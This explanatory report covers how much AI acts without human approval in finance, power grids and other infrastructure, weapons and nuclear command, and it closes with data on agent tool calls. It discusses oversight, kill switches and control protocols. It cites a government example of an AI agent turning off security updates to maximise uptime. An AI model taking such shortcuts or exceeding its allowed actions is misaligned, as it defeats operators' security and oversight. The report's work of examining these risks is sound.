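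Regulators have so far asked for more human approval. In October 2026 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, told firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask a person. Reuters' *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026) reports that the FSB also dropped a suggestion to treat agents as "synthetic employees", because agents do not reason like people and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. Andrew Bailey leads both the FSB and the Bank of England, so their positions are not entirely independent.

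Human approval is practical for a large payment or a new investment, which can usually wait an hour, but not for orders sent in microseconds. Breeden accepts that keeping a human in the loop for every agent action is unlikely to be realistic. She raised the possibility of a switch that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. It isn't clear how this would improve on existing trading halts. To stop only the faulty agents, an exchange would have to know which orders came from them. Stopping everyone would also shut out the buyers who might end the fall in prices.

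## Does AI control power, water and other infrastructure?

Machines make the fastest decisions in power grids and waterworks, but nearly all of these machines follow written rules. Utilities use AI mostly for slower jobs, such as forecasting demand and planning repairs, and a person usually acts on the result. In some places, though, machine-learning software adjusts cooling systems, batteries and phone networks without a person approving each change.

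### Layers of control

A grid stores very little electricity in its wires, so power plants have to match demand from moment to moment. When demand exceeds supply, generators slow slightly and the grid's frequency drops below its normal value, which is 60 hertz in North America and 50 in Europe. A large drop can damage turbines. Several layers of control keep the system in balance, each at its own speed:

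| Time | What responds | What it does | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under a tenth of a second | Protective relays | Open a circuit breaker if current or voltage looks like a short circuit | Fixed settings |
| Seconds | Turbine governors and load-shedding relays | Raise a plant's output as frequency falls, or cut off some customers if it falls too far | Fixed settings |
| Every few seconds | Automatic generation control | Raises or lowers output at selected plants | A formula |
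| Minutes | Dispatch software and control-room operators | Choose the cheapest safe mix of plants and deal with trouble | Optimisation software and human judgement |
| Hours to days | Planners | Schedule plants, reserves and repairs | Forecasts, many of them from machine learning |

Automatic generation control uses a simple formula. Software calculates how far an area's power exports are from the agreed amount, then adds the area's share of the power needed to correct the grid's frequency. Suppose an area should export 500 megawatts (MW) but exports only 450, leaving it 50 MW short. If the frequency is also 0.02 hertz too low, and the area must contribute 500 MW per hertz of error, its share of the correction is 10 MW. The software raises output to close the total shortfall of 60 MW. Operators supervise the system and can take over.

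Water works, refineries and power stations also have fast automatic controls. Controllers open valves and start pumps in programmed steps, and an independent safety system shuts the process down if, for example, the pressure passes a limit. Many nuclear reactors measure each important quantity through four separate channels and shut down when any two show it out of range.

Engineers call the computers that run physical equipment *operational technology*. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the American cybersecurity agency CISA and partners in six other countries, describes where AI fits into these systems. It classes the programmed routines in industrial controllers, and one type of safety system, as automation without machine learning. Large language models are mostly used on the business network, away from the machinery.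 Closer to the equipment, learned models are mostly used to look for early signs of failure and alert an operator.

The one exception that CISA and its partners list in the fast layers is that some newer controllers run small, pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or keep equipment in a known safe state. Wider use is difficult because AI may be too slow for strict timing requirements and may not meet safety standards. Operators also have little to gain from replacing a relay that already works and that an engineer can test against its settings.

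### What utilities use AI for

*Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand* (Wilden, October 2026) reports that utilities use AI to forecast demand and to decide which equipment needs maintenance first. Uneven results and poor records are holding back wider use. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done or why, which investigators would need to know after a blackout.

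Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* also lists weather forecasting and managing trees near power lines as uses of AI. It mentions two uses that are closer to controlling the grid: getting customers to use less power when demand is high, and coordinating many small generators and batteries.

On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission gave electricity, gas and water companies 60 days to list every use of AI. The order opens an inquiry, although Utility Dive's headline calls it an audit. The commission has not yet judged whether the companies' safeguards are adequate. Utilities will have to report twice a year, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026).

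The known uses of AI by New York utilities are modest. Consolidated Edison, which serves New York City, told Utility Dive that it uses AI for customer service, inspections, mapping and spotting faulty equipment early. National Grid uses it to find spare capacity for large new customers, and the New York Power Authority uses it to analyse drone footage of vegetation. The commission still worries that utilities are growing dependent on systems that can produce false information, fail in unfamiliar conditions or run with the wrong settings.

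Nuclear plants mostly use AI for documents and maintenance. Staff at Diablo Canyon in California use a generative AI tool to search the plant's huge technical archive. Other plants use AI to sort reports of equipment problems or check sensor data for signs of wear. None of these tools controls a reactor. *AI in nuclear operations*, a sponsored article (Martin and Tylecote, 2026), describes the industry's results as mixed.

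Mistakes in this advisory work can do harm, but the faster layers of control usually compensate for them. If a model underestimates tomorrow's peak demand of 30,000 MW by 3%, planners schedule 900 MW too little generation. Operators can see the shortfall developing over several hours and start reserve plants. The outcome is worse if several plants break down on the same day.

AI may soon have a more direct role in running the power grid. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission is funding AI tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time. These tools could be very useful, but an operator who has only seconds to accept a recommendation can do little to check it.

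### Where learned software acts by itself

Google has let AI control the cooling in some of its data centres since 2018. Every five minutes, the system reads thousands of sensors, predicts how much energy different settings would use, and picks those that use the least while meeting its safety constraints. The local control system checks these settings against the operators' limits before applying them, and operators can switch back to conventional control at any time. Google reported energy savings of about 30%. An earlier version only recommended settings to staff.

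Similar products run heating and ventilation in offices and shops, where a mistake usually causes discomfort before any serious harm. Some water treatment plants let software adjust how much air they pump into sewage tanks to keep useful bacteria alive. Too little air for too long would let pollution through, but the bacteria respond slowly enough for staff to notice. For years, some Dutch water companies have used software that learns customers' habits, predicts demand and sets the flow through treatment works.

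At least one chemical plant has gone further and given AI direct control of a hazardous process. For 35 days in 2022, the Japanese companies Yokogawa and JSR let a machine-learning system adjust valves on a distillation column, which separates liquids by boiling them. The plant later adopted the system permanently, though only for that column.

Grid batteries make money by charging when electricity is cheap and selling when it is expensive. Tesla's Autobidder and similar programs forecast prices and submit offers to the market with no human approving each one. In Australia, the market sets prices every five minutes. The grid operator's software then selects offers, excluding any that would overload a line, so a bad price forecast mostly costs the battery's owner money.

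A *virtual power plant* coordinates many small devices, such as home batteries, car chargers and water heaters, so that they act like one power station. In a two-hour test on 29 July 2025, more than 100,000 home batteries in California supplied an average of about 535 MW. Householders agree to take part and usually keep some battery charge in reserve, but they don't approve each instruction sent to their devices.

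The main danger is that one faulty instruction could reach every battery and make them all fail together. The grid of continental Europe keeps enough reserve to survive the sudden loss of 3,000 MW. At the Californian rate of about 5.35 kilowatts per battery, roughly 560,000 batteries would have to stop at once to exceed that. Half as many would be enough if the fault switched them from supplying power to charging. Today's largest fleets are probably too small to bring down a well-run grid by themselves, but they are growing, and the same fault could cause problems much sooner on a weak grid or a local line.

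Software has more freedom in phone networks than in power grids. Programs tilt antennas, shift traffic between masts and turn off transmitters at night to save energy. An AT&T outage in February 2024 shows how widely one wrong setting can disrupt service, although AI did not cause it. An employee connected misconfigured equipment, which triggered a safeguard that disconnected every device from the network. American regulators found that the outage lasted at least 12 hours and blocked more than 92 million calls, including over 25,000 to 911. Software with permission to change the same settings could make the same mistake.

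### The 2003 blackout

When a power line shuts off, its electricity shifts to the remaining lines, which can overload them and make the failure cascade. Suppose three lines can each carry 400 MW and each is carrying 300. If one fails, the other two have to carry 450 MW each, so their relays shut them off too. If each line had been carrying 250 MW, the other two would have carried 375 MW each and the failure would have stopped there. Operators therefore try to keep enough spare capacity for the grid to survive the loss of any single line or plant.

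On 14 August 2003, operators in Ohio lost that margin without knowing it. At 2:14 pm, a software bug silenced the alarms in the control room of the electricity company FirstEnergy. Between 3:05 and 3:41, three of the company's high-voltage lines sagged into trees it had failed to trim. The lines short-circuited and shut off, although none was carrying more than its rated load.

Just before 4:06 pm, a relay disconnected a fourth major line because its high current and low voltage resembled a short circuit, although nothing had touched the line. Power surged onto other routes, and relays shut off lines and generators across the region. By 4:13 pm, the cascade was over. About 50 million people in eight American states and Ontario had lost power, and more than 500 generating units had shut down.

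The relays worked as engineers had set them to. Each relay independently disconnects a particular line or generator to protect it from damage, even if this overloads the next one. The official investigation estimated that cutting off about 1,500 MW of customer demand around Cleveland and Akron before the fourth line failed might have prevented the wider blackout, which interrupted about 61,800 MW. People had time to do this but did not know they needed to.

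Official estimates put the blackout's cost in the United States at $4 billion to $10 billion. The epidemiologists Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell later estimated that it caused about 90 extra deaths in New York City alone. The damage was catastrophic by either measure. The blackout led to mandatory reliability standards for American grids.

### The Iberian blackout

The blackout of 28 April 2025 cut power to mainland Spain and Portugal, where nearly 60 million people live. The cause was too much voltage, not overloaded lines. Investigators for Europe's grid operators described it as the first of its kind in Europe.

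Voltage has to stay within a range, just as frequency does. Long power lines push voltage up when they carry little power. Some power stations hold it down by absorbing *reactive power*, the part of the electrical flow that maintains voltage but does no useful work. Spain's grid operator had scheduled ten conventional power stations to help control voltage that day. One dropped out the evening before, and the operator did not replace it. According to the Spanish government, several of the others absorbed less reactive power than they should have.

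Shortly after noon, power began to swing back and forth across the grid. Operators calmed the swings by cutting exports to France and connecting more lines, but this also raised the voltage. The cascade then went round a loop:

1. Plants disconnected to protect their equipment from high voltage.
2. The grid lost the reactive power those plants had been absorbing, and lines carried less current.
3. Voltage rose further, and more plants disconnected.

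The grid collapsed at 12:33 pm, about half a minute after the first large losses in the final sequence. Automatic load shedding, which cuts off customers, could not prevent the collapse. It helps when there is too little power, but it also leaves lines more lightly loaded, which tends to raise voltage. Spain's main business federation put the cost at about €1.6 billion, and officials linked several deaths to the outage. The grid operator and the power companies blamed each other.

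AI did not cause this blackout either, but the blackout suggests that AI could do harm even if it only plans. A decision made a day ahead about which plants to run left the grid short of voltage control when nobody had time to correct it. If an AI had proposed that schedule and planners had accepted it, the AI could have contributed to the blackout without operating any equipment.

AI is also unlikely to help reliably in such an emergency. Sharma and Pursiainen argue that it struggles during cascading failures because they differ from the patterns it learned and leave few records to learn from. Before 2025, Europe had no record of an overvoltage cascade on this scale. Sharma and Pursiainen would require human approval for restoring service and put people in command during a crisis, though they concede that stress and too much information also impair people's judgement. Neither arrangement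 would have helped much in the last half-minute before Spain's blackout.

### What governments advise

CISA and its partners generally advise against letting AI control infrastructure without human supervision. They write that large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions for operational technology. They also tell operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a human is in the loop, and to make sure any process using AI can return to conventional automation or manual control.

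CISA and its partners advise plants that send sensor readings to an AI system not to give that system a permanent connection back in. The AI can then predict that a pump will fail but cannot turn it off. Some manufacturers now build AI into their equipment, so the agencies also tell operators to ask what the AI does, whether it needs an internet connection, and how to disable it.

Returning to manual control works only if people still know how to run the plant. CISA and its partners warn that staff who rely on AI may lose those skills and may miss dangers that the AI has missed. They also say that an AI that directly influences equipment can make a problem worse before operators notice. Regular practice without the AI would help with overreliance, but only slower systems or independent limits would help when the AI acts before operators notice a problem.

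A second set of guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), covers AI agents. The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, published it in May 2026. They state that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure, but give no figures. They want organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks, never give them broad access to critical systems, and require human approval for high-impact actions. They also want the system's designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need approval.

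The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of an agent that turns off security updates to avoid restarts, because its goal is to keep a computer system running as much as possible. A similar shortcut at a water works could mean postponing maintenance or ignoring an alarm. But the agencies wrote their guidance for office computers and business networks, and it doesn't cover the timing of physical processes.

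Neither document is binding. Jennifer Ewbank, a former deputy director of the CIA, argues in HSToday's *Agentic AI Expands Critical Infrastructure Attack Surface Beyond Governance* that the US government should require human overrides, records of every action an agent takes, and isolation that limits the damage from a compromised agent. She says that AI already manages energy distribution in some places, but cites no source. Her proposal doesn't depend on that claim, because such rules are easier to introduce before companies connect agents to their equipment.

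According to Sharma and Pursiainen, the European Union's AI Act treats AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in running electricity, gas, heating, water or road traffic. The law allows fully automated operation, but people must be able to oversee the system.

### Gartner's forecast

The research and consulting firm Gartner (2026) forecasts that by 2028 a badly configured AI system will shut down nationally important infrastructure in a G20 country. Its analyst Wam Voster expects the cause to be a mistake, such as a faulty update or a misplaced decimal point, rather than an attack.

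Gartner's announcement contains little evidence for its prediction. Gartner gives no probability, cites no past incident, and does not define how much infrastructure would have to stop for the prediction to come true. Its main support is a hypothetical case in which a model misclassifies ordinary demand as instability and cuts off power to whole regions. Gartner also says that modern grids rely on AI to balance supply and demand in real time. That is misleading as a general description, because governors and automatic generation control do most of this balancing with fixed rules.

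Several consultants defended the forecast in Network World's *AI will likely shut down critical infrastructure on its own* (2026). Matt Morris of Ghostline Strategies gave the example of a pressure valve whose readings drift slowly. An experienced manager might recognise a developing fault, but an AI might treat each small change as normal. Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research argued that once AI influences a physical process, even indirectly, companies should treat it as part of the control system. The Iberian blackout supports that argument, but neither consultant offered evidence of how likely a national shutdown is.

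The forecast is most plausible for phone networks, where software already changes live settings and AT&T's outage showed how far one error can spread. A national power failure would be harder to cause, because most AI in the grid cannot operate switches and other layers would also have to fail. Such a failure could still happen if planners relied on a bad model when the grid was already weak.

Gartner recommends testing changes on a detailed simulation first, being able to reverse them quickly, and giving authorised staff a kill switch or another way to override the AI. Simulation and quick reversal would help against an error like a misplaced decimal point. A kill switch is safe only if something else takes over, as conventional controls do in Google's data centres. If an AI were coordinating half a million home batteries, turning it off without a replacement could cause the kind of sudden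 power loss that the grid has to withstand.

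## Which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision?

Some defensive guns and missile batteries fire at incoming threats without anyone approving the shot, and navies have used them since about 1980. A few drones can also search for a target and attack it without human help. But most armed drones in Ukraine still have a human pilot, and AI probably affects more strikes through software that proposes targets for officers to approve than through weapons that attack on their own. No country is known to let a machine decide to launch nuclear weapons.

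*A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), defines autonomous weapons as those that select targets and apply force without human intervention. But according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, the term has no settled meaning, and people routinely confuse it with "semi-autonomous" weapons, which strike targets a person has picked. It is clearer to ask what a person decides, when they decide it, and whether anyone can still call off the strike.

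| System | What a person decides | When | Can anyone call it off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx gun, automatic mode | Whether to switch the mode on | Before the threat appears | Yes, but within seconds |
| Patriot battery, semi-automatic mode | Whether to fire at each target | Often less than a minute before launch | Yes, until launch |
| Drone that locks on to a target | Which target to hit | In the last stretch of flight | Only while the radio link works |
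| Drone that searches for targets | The area and the type of target | Before launch, or before the search | Only if it has a working link |
| Target-proposing software | Whether to approve each target | Seconds to days before the strike | Yes, until launch, and later with some weapons |

### Guns and missiles that defend ships and bases

The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that protects warships from missiles. A missile that appears 6 kilometres away and flies at 300 metres per second will hit the ship in 20 seconds. In automatic mode, the gun's computer picks out fast objects heading for the ship, chooses the most dangerous, and fires up to 75 rounds a second at it. The crew decides beforehand whether to allow this and can stop the gun, so they are on the loop. In January 2024 the American destroyer *Gravely* used its Phalanx to shoot down a missile that Houthi forces in Yemen had fired, when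 the missile was about a mile from the ship.

These guns have hit the wrong targets, but there are usually few bystanders on the open sea. In 1996 a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down an American aircraft that was towing a practice target. Both crew members ejected and survived. Investigators found that an officer had given the order to fire while the aircraft was still within the gun's range.

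The Patriot, an American missile system, defends much larger areas, where friendly aircraft often fly. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two of these aircraft, killing three people. On 23 March, the software classified a British Tornado as a missile designed to attack radars. The battery's crew, who had about a minute to decide, fired and killed both airmen. The British inquiry also blamed the battery's poor communications, the crew's training, and a probable fault in the equipment that should have identified the Tornado as friendly.

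Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes the second case in *Army of None* (2018). On 2 April, a battery detected what looked like an incoming ballistic missile. An officer ordered the launchers made ready but did not order them to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as they were ready and killed the pilot of an American F/A-18.

A human had approved the first launch, so requiring approval would not have saved the Tornado. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2005 that the army had trained Patriot crews to trust the software, and it recommended giving the crews more control. Two of the Patriots' eleven engagements during the invasion were against friendly aircraft. The other nine were against ballistic missiles and apparently succeeded.

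### Drones that follow or find a target

Ukrainian and Russian pilots fly small explosive drones by watching video from an onboard camera. Radio jamming often cuts the video just before impact, when the drone is closest to the enemy. *Terminal guidance* is meant to solve this:

1. The pilot finds a vehicle and marks it on the screen.
2. Software on the drone memorises how the vehicle looks and follows it from one video frame to the next.
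3. The software steers the drone into the vehicle, even if the link fails.

The human chooses the target but may be unable to cancel the attack, for example if a civilian car pulls up beside the target vehicle after the link fails. The software can also lose its target and lock on to something similar.

Automatic guidance gives drones a large military advantage, so armies have an obvious incentive to adopt it. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, an American think tank, reported in 2025 that it raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. At those rates, an army needs fewer than two drones per hit instead of five to ten. The figures rely heavily on claims by Ukrainian developers and officials.

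The evidence about drones that choose their own targets is much weaker. Bondar found that about 10,000 of the nearly two million drones Ukraine bought in 2024, or roughly 0.5%, were AI-guided, and most of the AI-guided ones only followed targets that pilots had marked. The number of guided drones has grown a lot since then, but there seems to be no reliable public count, even for 2026, of drones that select targets themselves. The ICRC describes autonomous weapons as "already a reality" and says they are spreading fast, which is probably right but is little help in estimating how common they are in Ukraine.

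Individual reports suggest that some weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision. The Ukrainian company Saker said in 2023 that its drones had made a small number of attacks without human involvement. In 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service said that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets by itself. Companies may exaggerate to attract customers, and wartime intelligence services have their own reasons to publicize threats. Investigators can find a powerful processor in a drone's wreckage, but they usually can't tell from the wreckage whether a pilot chose the target.

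Such weapons existed long before the current war. Israel's Harpy, which dates from around 1990, circles over an area for hours and dives at enemy radars without human approval. The people who launch it choose the area and the type of target, but not the particular radar. It homes in on radar signals, and few civilian objects emit anything similar. Target identification is much harder for a drone that uses a camera to look for soldiers, because it would have to distinguish fighters from civilians and recognise when a fighter is surrendering.

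In 2021, UN investigators reported that forces in Libya had used a Turkish drone, the Kargu-2, programmed to attack without a link to its operator. Their report did not establish that the drone had killed anyone, though many newspapers treated this as the first killing by an autonomous weapon. The drone's manufacturer said that an operator had to select the target.

### Lavender

Software that proposes targets doesn't fire anything, so it falls outside most definitions of an autonomous weapon. It can still determine who dies if the people reviewing its proposals have too little time or information to reject them.

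In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham described in *+972 Magazine* an Israeli system called Lavender, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender used surveillance data to score nearly everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. At one point it had marked about 37,000 people. Officers checked a sample early in the war, found that the system was right about 90% of the time, and received permission to use its lists widely.

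According to one officer, a review then took about 20 seconds and mainly confirmed that the target was a man. At that speed, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. If the 90% figure held for the whole list, about 3,700 people on it were not militants. A reviewer who checked only their sex would have approved nearly all the men among them.

A separate program alerted officers when a marked man had gone home, where his family was likely to be. Officers said that hours sometimes passed before the air force bombed the house, and that occasionally the man had already left. Someone could have called off these strikes, but only if they had checked again whether he was there.

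The Israeli army denied much of this account. It said that Lavender was a database for comparing intelligence sources, that it did not predict who was a militant, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. The officers were anonymous, so outsiders cannot fully check their claims. Both accounts could be partly true, because the army was describing its rules and the officers were describing what they did. If the officers' account is accurate, this was nominal review, in which people approved targets too quickly to catch most errors.

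### Maven and the Minab school

Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to label objects in drone footage. The current system, built mainly by the software company Palantir, combines satellite images, sensor data and intelligence reports, suggests targets, and helps staff choose weapons for them. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported in 2024 that about 20 soldiers using Maven had performed as well as a targeting team of roughly 2,000 people did during the invasion of Iraq.

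The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Each target may have received more than 86 seconds of attention, because many teams work at once and can prepare targets well before a war. But the pace makes it harder to check that old information is still correct.

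Two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the town of Minab on the first day, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) relays a Bloomberg investigation in which officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026).

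Some headlines went further than this evidence. *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, a French summary of the same investigation, attributes the strike to Palantir's AI in its title, but its text lists overuse of Maven as one of several contributing factors. These accounts all rely on Bloomberg, so they do not independently confirm one another. The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek.

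Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). This is compatible with most of what the officials said. If an old record still listed the building as military, Maven could have worked as designed and recommended a school as a target. It would be most useful to know whether Maven showed staff how old the information was and whether anybody looked, and the full review might establish both.

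David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. EconoTimes notes that this was his opinion and that the inquiry had not been published. He is probably right, since a target recommendation from Maven does not by itself launch a Tomahawk. Newer Tomahawks can also change course in flight, so someone might have been able to stop the missiles if they had realised that the building was a school. A UN mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The strike also counts as catastrophic damage under the threshold of 50 deaths, even though a human was very likely in the loop.

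Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

*Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) quotes a Ukrainian drone developer who saw a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare in the Minab school strike. Supporters of AI targeting software hope it will make strikes more accurate. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, examined early American use of AI in Somalia. It found no evidence that AI had reduced civilian harm, which rose after the technology was introduced. AI did not necessarily cause the increase, because the United States also loosened its rules for strikes there in 2017.

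### The Pentagon's rules

The main American policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. The latest public version appears to be the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It says commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a human in the loop. The right level depends on the weapon and the situation. For a Phalanx, deciding when to switch on automatic mode may be enough.

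The directive does require extra review for weapons that can select and attack targets without further human involvement. Senior officials must approve such a weapon before development and again before the military fields it, according to AGORA's copy of *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are supervised systems that defend ships and bases from sudden attacks and do not select people as targets. The deputy defence secretary can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

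The directive does not ban killer robots, though people often describe it that way. Breaking Defense reports that the 2023 revision added ethical principles, a flowchart and a working group but no major new limits, and a Pentagon official told the publication that the policy does not prohibit any particular weapon. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, one reason for leaving the option open is that the United States might need these weapons if its competitors build them.

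On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum called NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the memorandum also requires annual reviews and keeps commanders personally accountable. Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona was worried about the speed and wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, to ask how he would protect troops and allies if the new version shortened testing or limited human judgement (Gallego, 2026). DefenseScoop first published the letter in *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

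Congress may write its own rules. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, 2026). A Senate committee approved such rules, but its approval does not make them law (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026).

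CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* identifies a larger gap. It argues that the definition should cover software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike, because such software is itself a weapon system. The Minab strike supports this, since the worst mistake came before anyone fired the missiles, and the directive focuses mostly on weapons that act after launch. A broader definition would not be enough, though, because reviewing software before it is fielded would not keep its intelligence records up to date.

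The Pentagon is trying to acquire many more drones. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that it wants this new command for drones to begin operating by 1 October 2027. Although the command is named for autonomous warfare, its approved mission is about "unmanned capabilities", and many of those drones could still have human pilots.

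### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic supplied Claude to the Pentagon on terms that prohibited its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded terms that allowed any lawful use. Its officials said that they did not plan to use Claude for either purpose, but that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out.

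Amodei refused in February, arguing that the most advanced AI models were "simply not reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons. He did not object to partly autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine, and he accepted that fully autonomous ones might eventually be important for defence. On 27 February, the day before the Iran war began, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge in California temporarily blocked these measures in March.

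The Pentagon reasonably points out that voters did not elect Anthropic, and a military cannot plan well if a supplier might withdraw its software over a policy disagreement. But "any lawful use" offers little assurance when the main American restriction on autonomous weapons is a policy that the Pentagon can rewrite in 90 days. NSPM-11 later strengthened the government's position by directing agencies to end contracts with companies that show a "repeated pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policy, according to Small Wars Journal. Companies can still refuse particular uses, but they may lose all their government business.

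### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. In August 2026 the UN secretary-general and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross called for binding rules "with even greater urgency", according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that 163 countries voted on 29 October for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons. Shortly before the vote, a Peruvian ambassador had proposed that negotiators draft a treaty by 2028.

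The conference in Geneva ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) explains that the convention works by consensus, so a few of its 128 members can block the rest. A group of government experts will instead draft an "instrument" in 2027 and 2028, and governments will then decide whether it should be binding. The United States preferred voluntary rules, while Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 countries that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one.

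The Swiss president of the conference called the outcome a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted it, and CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) describes the agreement as watered down. The experts at least have a text to write and a deadline, but the countries that blocked a commitment to a treaty this year can do the same in 2028.

Russia is right that the laws of war already prohibit attacks on civilians, whatever the weapon. The ICRC is concerned that the people who launch an autonomous weapon probably won't know exactly who or what it will strike, which makes it hard for them to follow those laws. It wants to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and to restrict the rest.

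Any treaty restricting these weapons would be difficult to enforce. Two drones can look identical even if one needs a pilot's approval to attack and the other doesn't, and a software update could quickly remove the need for approval. Inspectors could check limits on range, explosive power or numbers more easily.

### Nuclear weapons

The United States said in its 2022 nuclear policy review that it would keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France joined it in making a similar commitment that year. In November 2024 President Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia does not appear to have made a comparable public pledge.

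The Chinese commitment is narrower because it covers only the decision, not the information behind it. A president who has minutes to respond to a warning depends on the people and machines that produced it. Early-warning satellites detect the heat of missile launches, and radars then track the missiles. Conventional software has processed these signals for decades. In 2024 General Anthony Cotton, who led American nuclear forces, said he wanted AI to help sort the growing amount of data faster, while humans kept control of decisions. Governments reveal little about which machine-learning models they already use for this.

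Machine learning is poorly suited to early warning of nuclear attack. No real nuclear missile attack has ever been recorded, so developers have to train on simulations and tests. Even a very small error rate would also be a problem, because a system that checked for an attack once a minute and raised a false alarm once in a million checks would raise one about every two years.

People have caught such mistakes before. On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a false alarm, partly because a real attack would probably have involved many more missiles. Investigators later attributed the alert to sunlight reflecting off clouds. Petrov knew the system was new and did not fully trust it. An officer whose AI had been right for ten years might find it harder to disagree with it.

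The Soviet Union also built a system called Perimeter to ensure that it could retaliate if an attack killed its leaders. According to former Soviet officers, if Perimeter detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the military command, it passed the authority to launch to a small crew in a bunker. So in most accounts, humans made the last decision. Russian officials have said that Perimeter still exists, but outsiders don't know how it works today.

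Physical safeguards make an accidental launch by AI less likely. In American missile silos, for example, officers must turn keys after they receive a valid coded order, so a faulty warning model could not launch the missiles by itself. Outsiders cannot confirm that a nuclear-armed government keeps such steps in place for every weapon. The arms control treaties of recent decades provided for counting missiles and warheads, but none gave inspectors access to the software that warns of an attack or passes on the order to launch.

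## How often do AI agents act without human approval?

AI agents probably take most of their actions without a person approving each one, at least in software development, where people use them most. Nobody has measured this across all agents. Of the two largest studies, both from early 2026, one covers the actions of agents built on one company's models, and the other covers the tools that developers publish for any company's agents. Since then, several companies have made an automated check the default instead of human approval.

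### A million tool calls

An agent acts by making *tool calls*, which are requests to other software to do something, such as read a file, run a command or send an email. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from customers who build their own agents on Claude. Staff could not read the calls for privacy reasons, so they had Claude classify each one from its context, including the customer's instructions and the conversation so far. They checked Claude's accuracy on internal data where they could.

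About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a human approval step. A human appeared to be in the loop "in some way" for 73% of the calls, and 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent.

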